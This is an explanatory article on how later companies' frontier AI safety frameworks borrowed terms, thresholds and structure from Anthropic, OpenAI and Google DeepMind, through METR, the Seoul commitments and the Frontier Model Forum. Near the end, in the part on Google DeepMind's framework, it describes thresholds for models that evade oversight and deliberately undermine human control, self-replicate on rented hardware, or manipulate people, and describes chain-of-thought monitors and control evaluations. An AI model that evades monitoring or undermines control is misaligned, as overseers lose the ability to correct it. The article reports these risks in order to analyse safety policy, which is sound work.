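# Terminology and structure borrowed from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in later AI safety frameworks

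## Safety frameworks and the three companies that wrote them first

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do about them. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, set the threshold for "severe" at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic covers bias, misinformation and privacy in other policies. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The twelve frameworks most often address biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

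Most of a safety framework covers abilities that no model had when the company wrote it, which is unusual for a safety rule. Even the strictest biosafety level for laboratories covers pathogens that exist and that people have studied. Anthropic pointed out that its own higher levels would have to cover systems nobody had ever built, and compared the job to "building the airplane while flying it". A company writing a framework cannot yet run the decisive test or say exactly which protections will work. It tries to decide in advance anyway, because if it waits until the ability appears, it will have to decide with a finished model and customers waiting.

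AI models have since gained some of the foreseen abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released that September, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had first defined that level almost three years earlier.

### The basic terms, with one example

A capability threshold is a description of an ability, usually in words rather than numbers, that a company must provide stronger protection for once its model reaches it. For example, a company might set the threshold at a model that a student with one introductory biology course could use to make a known pathogen.

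Because a student could also go to a library, the companies look at uplift, which is how much further the student gets with the model than without it. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift. The result depends heavily on the baseline, which the companies define differently. Anthropic used search engines and textbooks. In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models, because including them would let every developer excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. OpenAI's 2025 wording, which METR reproduces, sets the baseline at the tools available in 2021. The same model could therefore give more uplift by one company's measure than by another's.

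A company tests a model for a particular ability by running an evaluation. Biologists may write questions and judge the model's answers, or the company may run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices with a task. METR notes that Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. A refusal during testing is weak evidence that a model is safe, since a determined user may find a way around it. For this reason, OpenAI planned from the start to test versions of its models that it had tuned for the misuse in question and stripped of protections.

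A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model's abilities from causing harm. Examples include training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because someone who steals them may be able to undo the refusal training.

Together, these make an if-then commitment. If evaluation shows that the model gives the student significant uplift, the company will not release it until certain safeguards are in place. The promise to halt is the part about not releasing the model or not training it further. Much of its appeal is that it requires little of a company until the condition is met. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help anyone build a weapon can still agree on what to do if it does. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell how firm the promise is until a model reaches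 the threshold.

### The three originals

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and centred on a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would require ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of test tasks for copying itself and surviving without human help. An ASL is technically a set of safeguards, but people, including Anthropic, also use the term for models, as in "an ASL-3 model". Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any model that needed ASL-3. It also promised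 to pause scaling, or delay release, whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to protect them.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in each of four "Tracked Risk Categories", whereas Anthropic used one scale for the whole model. The categories were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded models before and after safeguards, and based its decisions mainly on the second score. It would release only models that scored medium or below, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. In the biological example, a model would be graded high if it enabled a student with an introductory course to make a weapon, and critical if it enabled anyone at all to make a known one. OpenAI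 admitted that its estimates of where the levels lay were speculative.

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* on 17 May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own. It called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, Google DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause harm in a field, then worked out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. Biology had two CCLs, one for helping non-experts develop known threats and one for helping experts develop new ones. Because a model can cross a threshold between two rounds of testing, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" to flag models while they were still some distance below it. It aimed to repeat these with every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better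 algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It had also drawn up graded levels of security and deployment safeguards, but had not yet decided which level each CCL required. It described the framework as exploratory and hoped to have it working by early 2025.

These documents resemble each other, but their terms and thresholds do not match exactly. OpenAI used "critical" for the top level of a four-level scale, while Google DeepMind called every threshold a "Critical Capability Level" (CCL). Its CCL for helping non-experts develop known biological threats falls somewhere between OpenAI's "high" and "critical" levels. A later company that uses "critical" in its own framework could be following either company.

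The three companies' promises to halt also differed in strictness, so later frameworks had no single original obligation to borrow. Anthropic flatly promised to pause. OpenAI tied release and development to a score, which left room to dispute the score but little room to dispute the consequences. Google DeepMind wrote that if safeguards were not ready in time, it would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. That alternative gives a company considerable leeway.

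The three companies themselves built on others' work. Anthropic wrote its policy in the spirit of a scheme that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR, were already developing. Google DeepMind presented its framework as a first step in putting into practice "Responsible Capability Scaling", a set of principles then under wider discussion. OpenAI acknowledged the companies and groups that had published Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Anthropic was more open about wanting imitators. In an October 2024 note, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it described its goal as giving others an example to draw on.

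### The frameworks that followed

All nine later companies had published their frameworks by March 2025, when METR released an earlier edition of its survey. The table lists the titles and dates of all twelve frameworks.

| Company | Framework | First published | Newest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 |
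| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | by March 2025 | first version |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | by March 2025 | first version |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | by March 2025 | fuller text by July 2026 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | by March 2025 | first version |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | by March 2025 | first version |
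| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | by March 2025 | first version |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | by March 2025 | first version |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | by March 2025 | fuller text by July 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | by March 2025 | first version |

The last column is reliable for Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to the dates shown, which come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's entry may become outdated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds.

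The column is less certain for the other nine. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, records a later update only for xAI. Yet Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, includes both xAI and Meta among the companies that published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. If METR's list missed Meta's revision, it may have missed others, so "first version" means only that the list records no newer one.

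### Word, structure and obligation

The titles show limited borrowing. Seven of the nine later companies call their document a "framework", six put "frontier" in the name, and none uses "responsible scaling". "Framework" and "frontier" are common words in the industry, so their use is weak evidence that one company read another's document.

A company can copy another company's safety framework at three depths, together or separately. The shallowest is wording, such as "critical" or "tracked". The next is structure, or how the parts fit together: a list of risk areas, a threshold or a scale of grades for each, and evaluations that determine which safeguards apply. The deepest is obligations, or what the company must do, when, and with what exceptions.

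Microsoft and OpenAI have used the same title for documents with different purposes. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is its main safety policy. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document with the same name to explain how its practices fit the requirements of Californian law and the European code of practice. OpenAI's own thresholds stayed in the Preparedness Framework. Whether OpenAI had Microsoft's title in mind is unknown, and the shared title doesn't indicate either company's duties.

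Frameworks with a similar structure can also differ in what they oblige a company to do. METR's December 2025 survey of twelve frameworks found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting deployment in nine, but not the same nine. Magic had thresholds but no condition for halting deployment, while Naver had such a condition but, by METR's reading, no thresholds to trigger it. Amazon and xAI had both, but METR found nothing in their frameworks about halting development, which the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks all included at the time. NVIDIA had a condition for halting development but no capability thresholds. The survey records only whether each element is present, not how firm the commitment is, so the real differences are probably larger.

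Similar wording is weak evidence of copying. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2023 of a person with an introductory undergraduate biology course, and Anthropic's current threshold refers to people with undergraduate degrees in science or engineering. One company may have followed the other, or both may have listened to the same biosecurity experts. A distinctive phrase in the same place in the same scheme is better evidence, and a company's own acknowledgement is better still.

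Obligations are the hardest part to compare, because many are loosely worded even in the frameworks they come from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score three times the median, but still only 54 percent.

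## How the wording reached later companies

A company drafting a safety framework in early 2025 could use wording similar to that of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind without having read their frameworks. By then METR, two governments and an industry body had published texts that influenced the three original frameworks, summarised them or turned them into a template.

### METR's proposal and the Seoul commitments

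METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out a week after Anthropic's policy, though METR had been discussing the idea with several parties before that. METR defined a responsible scaling policy as one in which a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up. METR wanted each policy to have five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. "Limits" are the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe, and "response" covers whether the developer will pause if it can't improve its protections in time. METR supplied sample language for each part, inviting companies to copy it from the outset, and hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

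METR's biological example already looks like a short version of a later framework. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a weapon, the developer would need safeguards that stop users from getting that help, and security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the weights. The developer would not deploy the model, even internally, without those safeguards. If its security fell short, it would protect the weights as well as it could and build no more such models until its security was good enough.

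METR also offered an exception that would let a developer keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was still scaling and that this was no longer safe.

That autumn the British government took up the idea and called it "Responsible Capability Scaling". This was one of nine areas in which it asked companies to describe their practices (Microsoft, 2023). Anthropic and Microsoft both responded under that heading, about seven months before the Seoul summit.

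On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced jointly with South Korea. They promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and agreed on what it would contain. Under clause II they set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under clause III, which again pairs safety with security, they explain which safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds. Under clause IV they set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and promise in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other clauses cover testing, continued investment, internal responsibility, publication and the role of outsiders.

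The Seoul text has none of the originals' distinctive terms, such as "critical" levels, "tracked" categories, AI Safety Levels or "uplift". Under it, a company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people will use the model. The text therefore explains why later frameworks have the same parts, but not why some of them give those parts the same names.

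The Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Google DeepMind had published its framework only four days before the commitments, so any influence the company had probably came through the negotiations.

Later companies trace their frameworks to the Seoul commitments. Microsoft writes that its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has its "genesis" in them, and Amazon presents its framework as consistent with its endorsement of them. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) describes the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, as a culmination of its Seoul pledge. The dates are also consistent with this influence. In August 2024 METR could find only three detailed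 policies, plus a related one from Magic, a company that builds coding models, but seven months later there were twelve.

The pledge did not lead every signatory to publish a framework, and it does not account for every framework that exists. METR's December 2025 survey covers twelve companies, including ten of the sixteen signatories, and lists papers from IBM and Samsung separately as "similar documents". The other two of the twelve, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the sixteen, although four more companies joined the pledge later.

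### METR's digest and template

METR's August 2024 digest put the three originals side by side for the first time since Seoul. METR quoted clauses I to IV of the commitments, then sorted excerpts from the frameworks under eight headings, including model weight security, full capability elicitation and conditions for halting. It presented the excerpts as filling out the commitments' "high-level objectives". Someone drafting a framework could find most of OpenAI's scale for biological and cyber risks there, a page away from Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. METR also called all three schemes "capability thresholds", although OpenAI had graded risk. Almost any phrase from the originals could therefore have reached later companies through the digest. Wording that METR quoted verbatim still originated with the company it quoted, even if a later company read it in the digest.

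METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* gave companies a draft to fill in. It is undated, but its most recent source is from December 2024. METR wrote it for developers whose models trail the leading ones, and it works in two stages.

A company begins with tests that are easy to run. Its model must score below chosen limits on general benchmarks, such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on benchmarks more closely related to the hazard, such as questions about laboratory protocols. METR suggested setting these limits well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024. The developer must also not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions is not met, stricter rules apply, and the company tests directly for the hazardous abilities. Before each large step up in training, it writes a safety case, an evidence-based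 argument that the step is safe, which an outside body must approve. If the company cannot show that its safeguards match the model's abilities, it halts.

METR left blanks for the scores, the threshold definitions and the name of the responsible committee. Two of the blanks come directly from clause II of the Seoul commitments. One is for how the company determined its thresholds, and the other is for scenarios in which its models "would pose intolerable risk". In *Published company policies*, METR calls its drafts illustrative, says they are not recommendations and offers to talk with any company working on a policy. METR's later template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the EU code.

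### The Frontier Model Forum

Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2023. Amazon also takes part, and describes such bodies as a chance "to adopt recommendations from other leading companies".

The Frontier Model Forum gives its main advice on structure in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The brief is undated, but it refers to METR's digest as recent and counts only a handful of published frameworks, so it probably dates from between September 2024 and January 2025. The Forum drew on the Seoul commitments, its members' frameworks and outside experts, and called the result a preliminary consensus among member firms. It matched each component to one or more Seoul clauses in footnotes.

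In the brief, the Forum mixes its members' terms. It says a company should define "critical capability and risk thresholds", which recalls Google DeepMind, and carry out "pre-mitigation" assessments, which recalls OpenAI. The Forum didn't attach either company's name to these terms, so Amazon could have seen "critical capability" and "thresholds" in the same phrase without reading Google DeepMind's framework.

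Some of the meaning changed as the wording spread. Google DeepMind had planned to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which a company can at least estimate. The Forum suggested testing after every "2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities", but it is hard to know what a sixfold increase in capability would be. The rule on halting also became looser. The Seoul signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case, while the Forum asked companies without effective safeguards to take "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". METR's 2023 example had covered internal use as well as public deployment.

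The table sets the headings side by side. The Forum has one more, "Risk Identification", which it ties to clause I.

| What the company does | METR, 2023 | Seoul clause | Frontier Model Forum | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the dangerous abilities | Limits | II | Capability and Risk Thresholds | Critical Capability Thresholds | Capabilities and risks |
| Tests for them | Evaluation | I, II | Capability and Risk Assessments | Evaluating Frontier Models for Critical Capabilities | Evaluation and assessment |
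| Applies safeguards | Protections | III | Risk Mitigation | Risk Mitigations | Mitigations |
| Stops if safeguards fall short | Response | IV | within Risk Mitigation | within Risk Mitigations | within Mitigations |
| Assigns responsibility and reports | Accountability | VI–VIII | Risk Governance | Governing our Frontier Model Safety Framework | Governance |

Stopping had its own heading in METR's proposal, its own clause in the Seoul commitments, and its own heading again in METR's digest and template. The Forum, Amazon and Microsoft all moved it into the part on safeguards. Amazon and Microsoft may have followed the Forum, but the arrangement is natural and they could easily have arrived at it independently.

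The Frontier Model Forum's next brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (7 February 2025), came too late to shape most of the frameworks. It distinguishes thresholds based on computing power, estimated risk, capabilities and outcomes. The Forum judged computing power useful only as a first filter, since better algorithms let smaller models do more, and found numerical risk estimates too unreliable for now. Capability thresholds were the workable compromise and already the most common choice. For thresholds based on outcomes, the Forum borrowed from an announcement Meta had made four days before the brief.

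### What the companies acknowledge

Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its framework, which shows that the two were in contact but not how much of the wording, if any, came from METR. Amazon's borrowing from the Forum is easier to trace. The framework's footnotes cite a Forum brief on types of safety testing for the meaning of "uplift" and of "safeguards evaluation", a test of whether the protections on a model are good enough.

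G42 says it built its framework in collaboration with METR and SaferAI, another group that works on AI risk. In its press release, G42 adds that their insights helped shape its governance and strategies for reducing risk. This acknowledgement is broader than Amazon's but also does not identify any wording.

Microsoft had a channel to OpenAI separate from published frameworks. In its 2023 reply to the British government, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes the two companies had set up in 2021. They had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model was first released or used in further products. Their teams prepared written records for each review, and the board had examined several leading models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product.

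The board gave Microsoft an early view of OpenAI's thinking. Almost two months before OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, Microsoft mentioned in its reply to the government that OpenAI was working on a "Responsible Development Policy". The board also makes it harder to tell who borrowed from whom, because if the two companies worked out thresholds together, some ideas in OpenAI's framework may have been partly Microsoft's. Microsoft gave neither the wording of those thresholds nor any grading scale, so outsiders can't compare them with the later texts.

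One of Microsoft's terms, "leading indicator", appears to be its own. In 2023 the company wrote of "leading indicators of potential model risk". Its 2025 framework calls the first screening of a model a "leading indicator assessment", which uses general benchmarks for reasoning, planning and software engineering.

### Telling a copy from a shared source

Two frameworks may match simply because they cover the same subject. Amazon's framework and METR's template both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. These are also the dangers that frameworks address most often, so the match is weak evidence of borrowing.

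When two frameworks share wording that their subject alone would not produce, both writers may have used an older text. Microsoft requires security for its high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", and METR's template has "most cybercrime organizations or insider threats". Both probably adapted the phrase from a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute, which they both cite. RAND defines its third security level as enough to "thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". The word "most" is in both later versions and not in RAND's, but one shared word is too little evidence that one copied the other.

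Direct copying is the better explanation when two texts share several unusual choices, no common source accounts for them, and the dates allow it. Microsoft's passage on elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do, meets these conditions when compared with METR's. Both texts give the same steps in the same order. The model is fine-tuned, then "prompted and scaffolded" for best performance, with a "multi-agent setup" as an example, and finally connected to whatever tools and plugins "will maximize" its results. A writer working independently would probably have chosen other examples, or at least another order.

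METR's template also calls for a "good-faith attempt" to determine what a model could do, and Microsoft's executives must confirm a "good faith attempt" to determine its "ultimate capabilities". Both documents use "robustly" for tasks that a model fails even when testers try hard to make it succeed. Their rules for revising the framework match even more closely. Both begin with "Any updates to our practices will be reviewed", according to the text of Microsoft's version that METR reprints in its 2025 survey.

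Microsoft did not keep all the obligations in that rule. In the template, a committee must review and approve a change at least two weeks before the company adopts it, and the company publishes the change at once. At Microsoft, one officer reviews the change beforehand, with no minimum period, and the company publishes it at once "where appropriate".

Who borrowed from whom is less certain than the match in wording. METR's template is undated, and METR had been offering companies sample language since 2023, so Microsoft may have used an older METR text. METR could in principle have drawn on a Microsoft draft. METR is still the most likely source, since it wrote its template for others to use. Microsoft kept the elicitation passage almost unchanged in its revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). It also kept the sentence about Seoul, although it now decides which models to screen based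 mainly on laws in Europe, California and New York.

OpenAI is the likely source of a different part of Microsoft's framework. Microsoft grades models low, medium, high or critical, both before and after applying safeguards. Software security teams commonly rate flaws on the same four-level scale, so Microsoft could have chosen it on its own. It is much less likely to have independently combined that scale with two rounds of grading and a rule that only low or medium models can be released. Neither the Seoul text nor METR's template contains that combination. METR's digest reproduces parts of it, but as quotations from OpenAI.

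The table grades each link by how well the evidence supports it, and names the main weakness.

| Link | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments to Microsoft, Amazon and G42 | Strong | Explains the parts of a framework, not their names |
| Frontier Model Forum to Amazon | Strong for two definitions | The rest of the resemblance could be coincidence |
| METR to G42 | Strong for involvement | No identified wording |
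| METR to Amazon | Strong for contact | No record of what METR's feedback changed |
| METR to Microsoft | Fairly strong | The template has no date |
| OpenAI to Microsoft | Fairly strong | The two companies had worked on thresholds together |
| Google DeepMind to Amazon | Moderate | The Forum had used nearly the same phrase |
| Anthropic to Amazon and Microsoft | Weak, except through Seoul and METR | Little distinctive wording in common |

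### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. In February 2026 it described this hope as a "race to the top", in which companies have reason to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. It judged that the hope had partly come true because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of Anthropic's announcement. It added that some companies had since built filters like its own to block biological weapons work, and that the principles behind the voluntary policies had helped inform laws in California, New York and Europe.

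The claim is plausible for OpenAI, which published its framework three months after Anthropic's and in it acknowledged earlier policies of this kind. But OpenAI was already working on a policy five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and it had been reviewing models with Microsoft since 2021. Anthropic may have sped up OpenAI's policy or influenced its form without being the reason OpenAI wrote one. Google DeepMind took eight months, which is long for "a few" months, and placed its framework under the British heading of responsible capability scaling.

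Anthropic names no company beyond these two, and the evidence suggests that the later ones mostly drew on other sources. Microsoft credits the Seoul text, Amazon credits the Seoul text, METR and the Forum, and G42 credits METR and SaferAI. Anthropic was one of the models for the Seoul text and a founder of the Forum, so it can fairly claim an indirect influence on most of the nine. It shares that influence with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR, whose scheme Anthropic had itself drawn on. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft adopted Anthropic's term "AI Safety Levels", and both chose terms closer to those of Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

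"Race" is also a doubtful description of early 2025, because seven of the nine later companies had promised governments a framework by a fixed date and could meet that deadline without trying to outdo anyone. Magic is the most likely exception. It was not among the sixteen companies that made commitments at Seoul, yet it had a policy by August 2024, about half a year before the deadline. Possible reasons include Anthropic's example and METR's open invitation to copy its wording.

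## "Critical capability" thresholds: Google DeepMind and Amazon

Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" differs by one word from Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" (CCLs). Google DeepMind attached tests, a safety margin and protective measures to its levels, and Amazon adopted only some of these. The two companies also set their thresholds at different levels of capability, especially for AI that does AI research.

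Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) came out on 4 February, days before Amazon published its own framework for the AI summit in Paris. Amazon's staff therefore had almost nine months to study version 1.0 but only days to study version 2.0.

### How a Critical Capability Level worked

Google DeepMind derived each level from a threat path. One level covers non-experts who want a known biological threat. Many dangerous agents are out of their reach because they don't know which ones could do great harm or how to acquire and misuse them. A model that suggested plausible attacks or gave detailed instructions could supply that knowledge. Google DeepMind reasoned similarly about cyberattacks. A severe attack on a well-defended target takes skill at every stage, and a model that can write, program and use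 tools might get an amateur past the difficult stages.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had seven critical capability levels in four domains. Biology, cybersecurity and machine learning research had two each. Autonomy had one, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

Google DeepMind set the pass mark for its early warning evaluations below the critical capability level (CCL) and called the gap a safety buffer. The buffer had to be large enough that a model scoring just under the pass mark would not reach the CCL before the next round of tests, which came after a sixfold increase in effective compute. The size of the buffer therefore depended on how often the company tested and how quickly it guessed an ability would grow, although some abilities grow in jumps.

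In version 2.0, Google DeepMind renamed the pass mark an "alert threshold" and dropped the fixed intervals. It would test its most powerful models "regularly", and test more often or move the alert threshold if progress made the buffer too small. This is more adaptable, but it gives outsiders no schedule to hold the company to.

A model that reaches the alert threshold has not necessarily reached the CCL. Google DeepMind then assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from it, the plan may consist only of further tests. If it is close, the plan will usually include security for the weights and safeguards on how people use the model.

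Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set separate levels for security and deployment measures. The five security levels ranged from ordinary corporate security to preventing almost all employees from accessing the model weights. At the highest of the four deployment levels, Google DeepMind would be highly confident that nobody could access the dangerous capability, though it said it did not yet know how to achieve this.

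In version 2.0, Google DeepMind matched security levels to CCLs for the first time. For each misuse CCL, it recommended a level on RAND's five-step scale, where higher levels should withstand more capable thieves. It chose level 2 for the CBRN CCL and both cyber CCLs, level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that fully automates it. The choices depend on who would want to steal the model and what the security would cost. A leaked model that helps people make CBRN weapons could do great damage, but the people it would help most have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. Stolen cyber tools would allow large-scale attacks, but defenders may also have improved by then.

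Level 2 is surprisingly low compared with version 1.0, where even the first step above ordinary corporate security corresponded to at least RAND's third level. The levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind might adjust them if similar models were already widely available and had not contributed to severe harm, or if it thought the benefits of releasing the weights outweighed the risks. It said the recommendations would be effective only if the whole industry followed them.

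For deployment, Google DeepMind replaced the ladder with a procedure. Developers build safeguards and write a safety case that considers the likelihood and severity of misuse. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. After release, the company keeps updating the case, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards.

Version 2.0 also introduced two levels for deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. At the lower level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out serious loss of control. Google DeepMind's proposed remedy is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. At the higher level, such a monitor is no longer enough, and Google DeepMind could offer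 only further research. To show that monitoring still works, a developer would run a "control evaluation", a red-teaming exercise that tests whether the monitor would catch a model that was trying to cause harm.

### From version 2.0 to version 3.0

Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* in September 2025. Like versions 1.0 and 2.0, it had seven levels, but Google had rewritten most of them.

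Earlier versions defined the CBRN and cyber levels by what a model could help someone do. In version 3.0, a model reaches these levels if its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, as well as on what the model can do. Testing the model is therefore no longer enough to tell whether it has reached one of these levels, although they are still called capability levels.

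The lower level for AI research also changed in each version. In version 1.0 it was a model that could significantly accelerate research, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast. In version 2.0 the example was AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate, and the level covered a model that "can or has been used" to bring this about. Version 3.0 gives no figure, and the model must already have been used to accelerate progress. Google may judge this from its own rate of progress as well as from test scores, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort than it does into using its models for AI research. If Google can recognise a level only after the acceleration has happened, any advance notice has to come from the alert threshold.

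Google also added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It moved the two levels for deceptive models to a section on misalignment and made them "illustrative only", with no rule for what risk is acceptable. For the AI research levels, the company now had to review a safety case before large-scale internal use of a model, as well as before release.

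### Amazon's three thresholds

Amazon has one threshold in each of three domains. The table shows them beside Google DeepMind's levels, with numbers where a domain has more than one.

| Domain | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biology only. (1) Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known threats. (2) Significantly enables an expert to develop novel ones. | CBRN. Significantly assists a low-resourced actor, who becomes substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event. | CBRN. Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale. | CBRN. Gives expert-level, interactive instruction, with material uplift that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. |
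| Cyber | (1) Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. (2) Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. | (1) Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. (2) Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. | Gives material uplift that would enable a moderately skilled actor to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. |
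| AI research | (1) Significantly accelerates research, e.g. 3x. (2) Could fully automate it at a fraction of human labour costs. | (1) Substantially accelerates progress, e.g. 2x. (2) Can fully automate research at a competitive cost. | (1) Has substantially accelerated progress. (2) Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost. | Replaces human researchers and fully automates the research, development and deployment of frontier models that will pose severe risk. |
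| Other | Autonomy | Deceptive alignment, two levels | Harmful manipulation; misalignment, two illustrative levels | None |

The two companies' thresholds are most alike on weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a May 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set out the biological thresholds of six member firms, including Amazon and Google DeepMind. It found that they typically depend, with slight variations, on whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

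Even so, a model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. A model that helped a novice make a known biological agent, but not use it as a weapon, could reach version 1.0's level, which only requires developing the threat. It would not reach Amazon's, which requires that the novice be able to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon's threshold is lower than version 2.0's in another respect, because it has no mass-casualty condition.

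The baselines also differ. Amazon measures uplift against "other publicly available research or tools", such as internet search. If those tools improve as fast as the models, each new model will seem to add little, even as the public becomes more able to do harm. The Frontier Model Forum described this as a "shifting goalpost", but also warned that a baseline fixed in one year might become too inflexible. Amazon does not specify whether a rival's chatbot counts as a tool. Google addressed this in version 3.0 by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

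In cybersecurity it is harder to tell whose threshold is higher, because the companies measure different things. Google DeepMind considered the whole attack, including who could carry it out and, in version 2.0, what it would cost. Amazon considers only the work of finding unknown software flaws and turning them into working attacks. A model that automated attacks on small firms through old, well-known flaws they had not patched could reach Google DeepMind's first cyber level without coming near Amazon's threshold. A model that was excellent at finding new flaws but little help with the rest of an attack could cross only Amazon's. Amazon's typical attacker, who has an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, also needs less help than the amateur in version 1.0.

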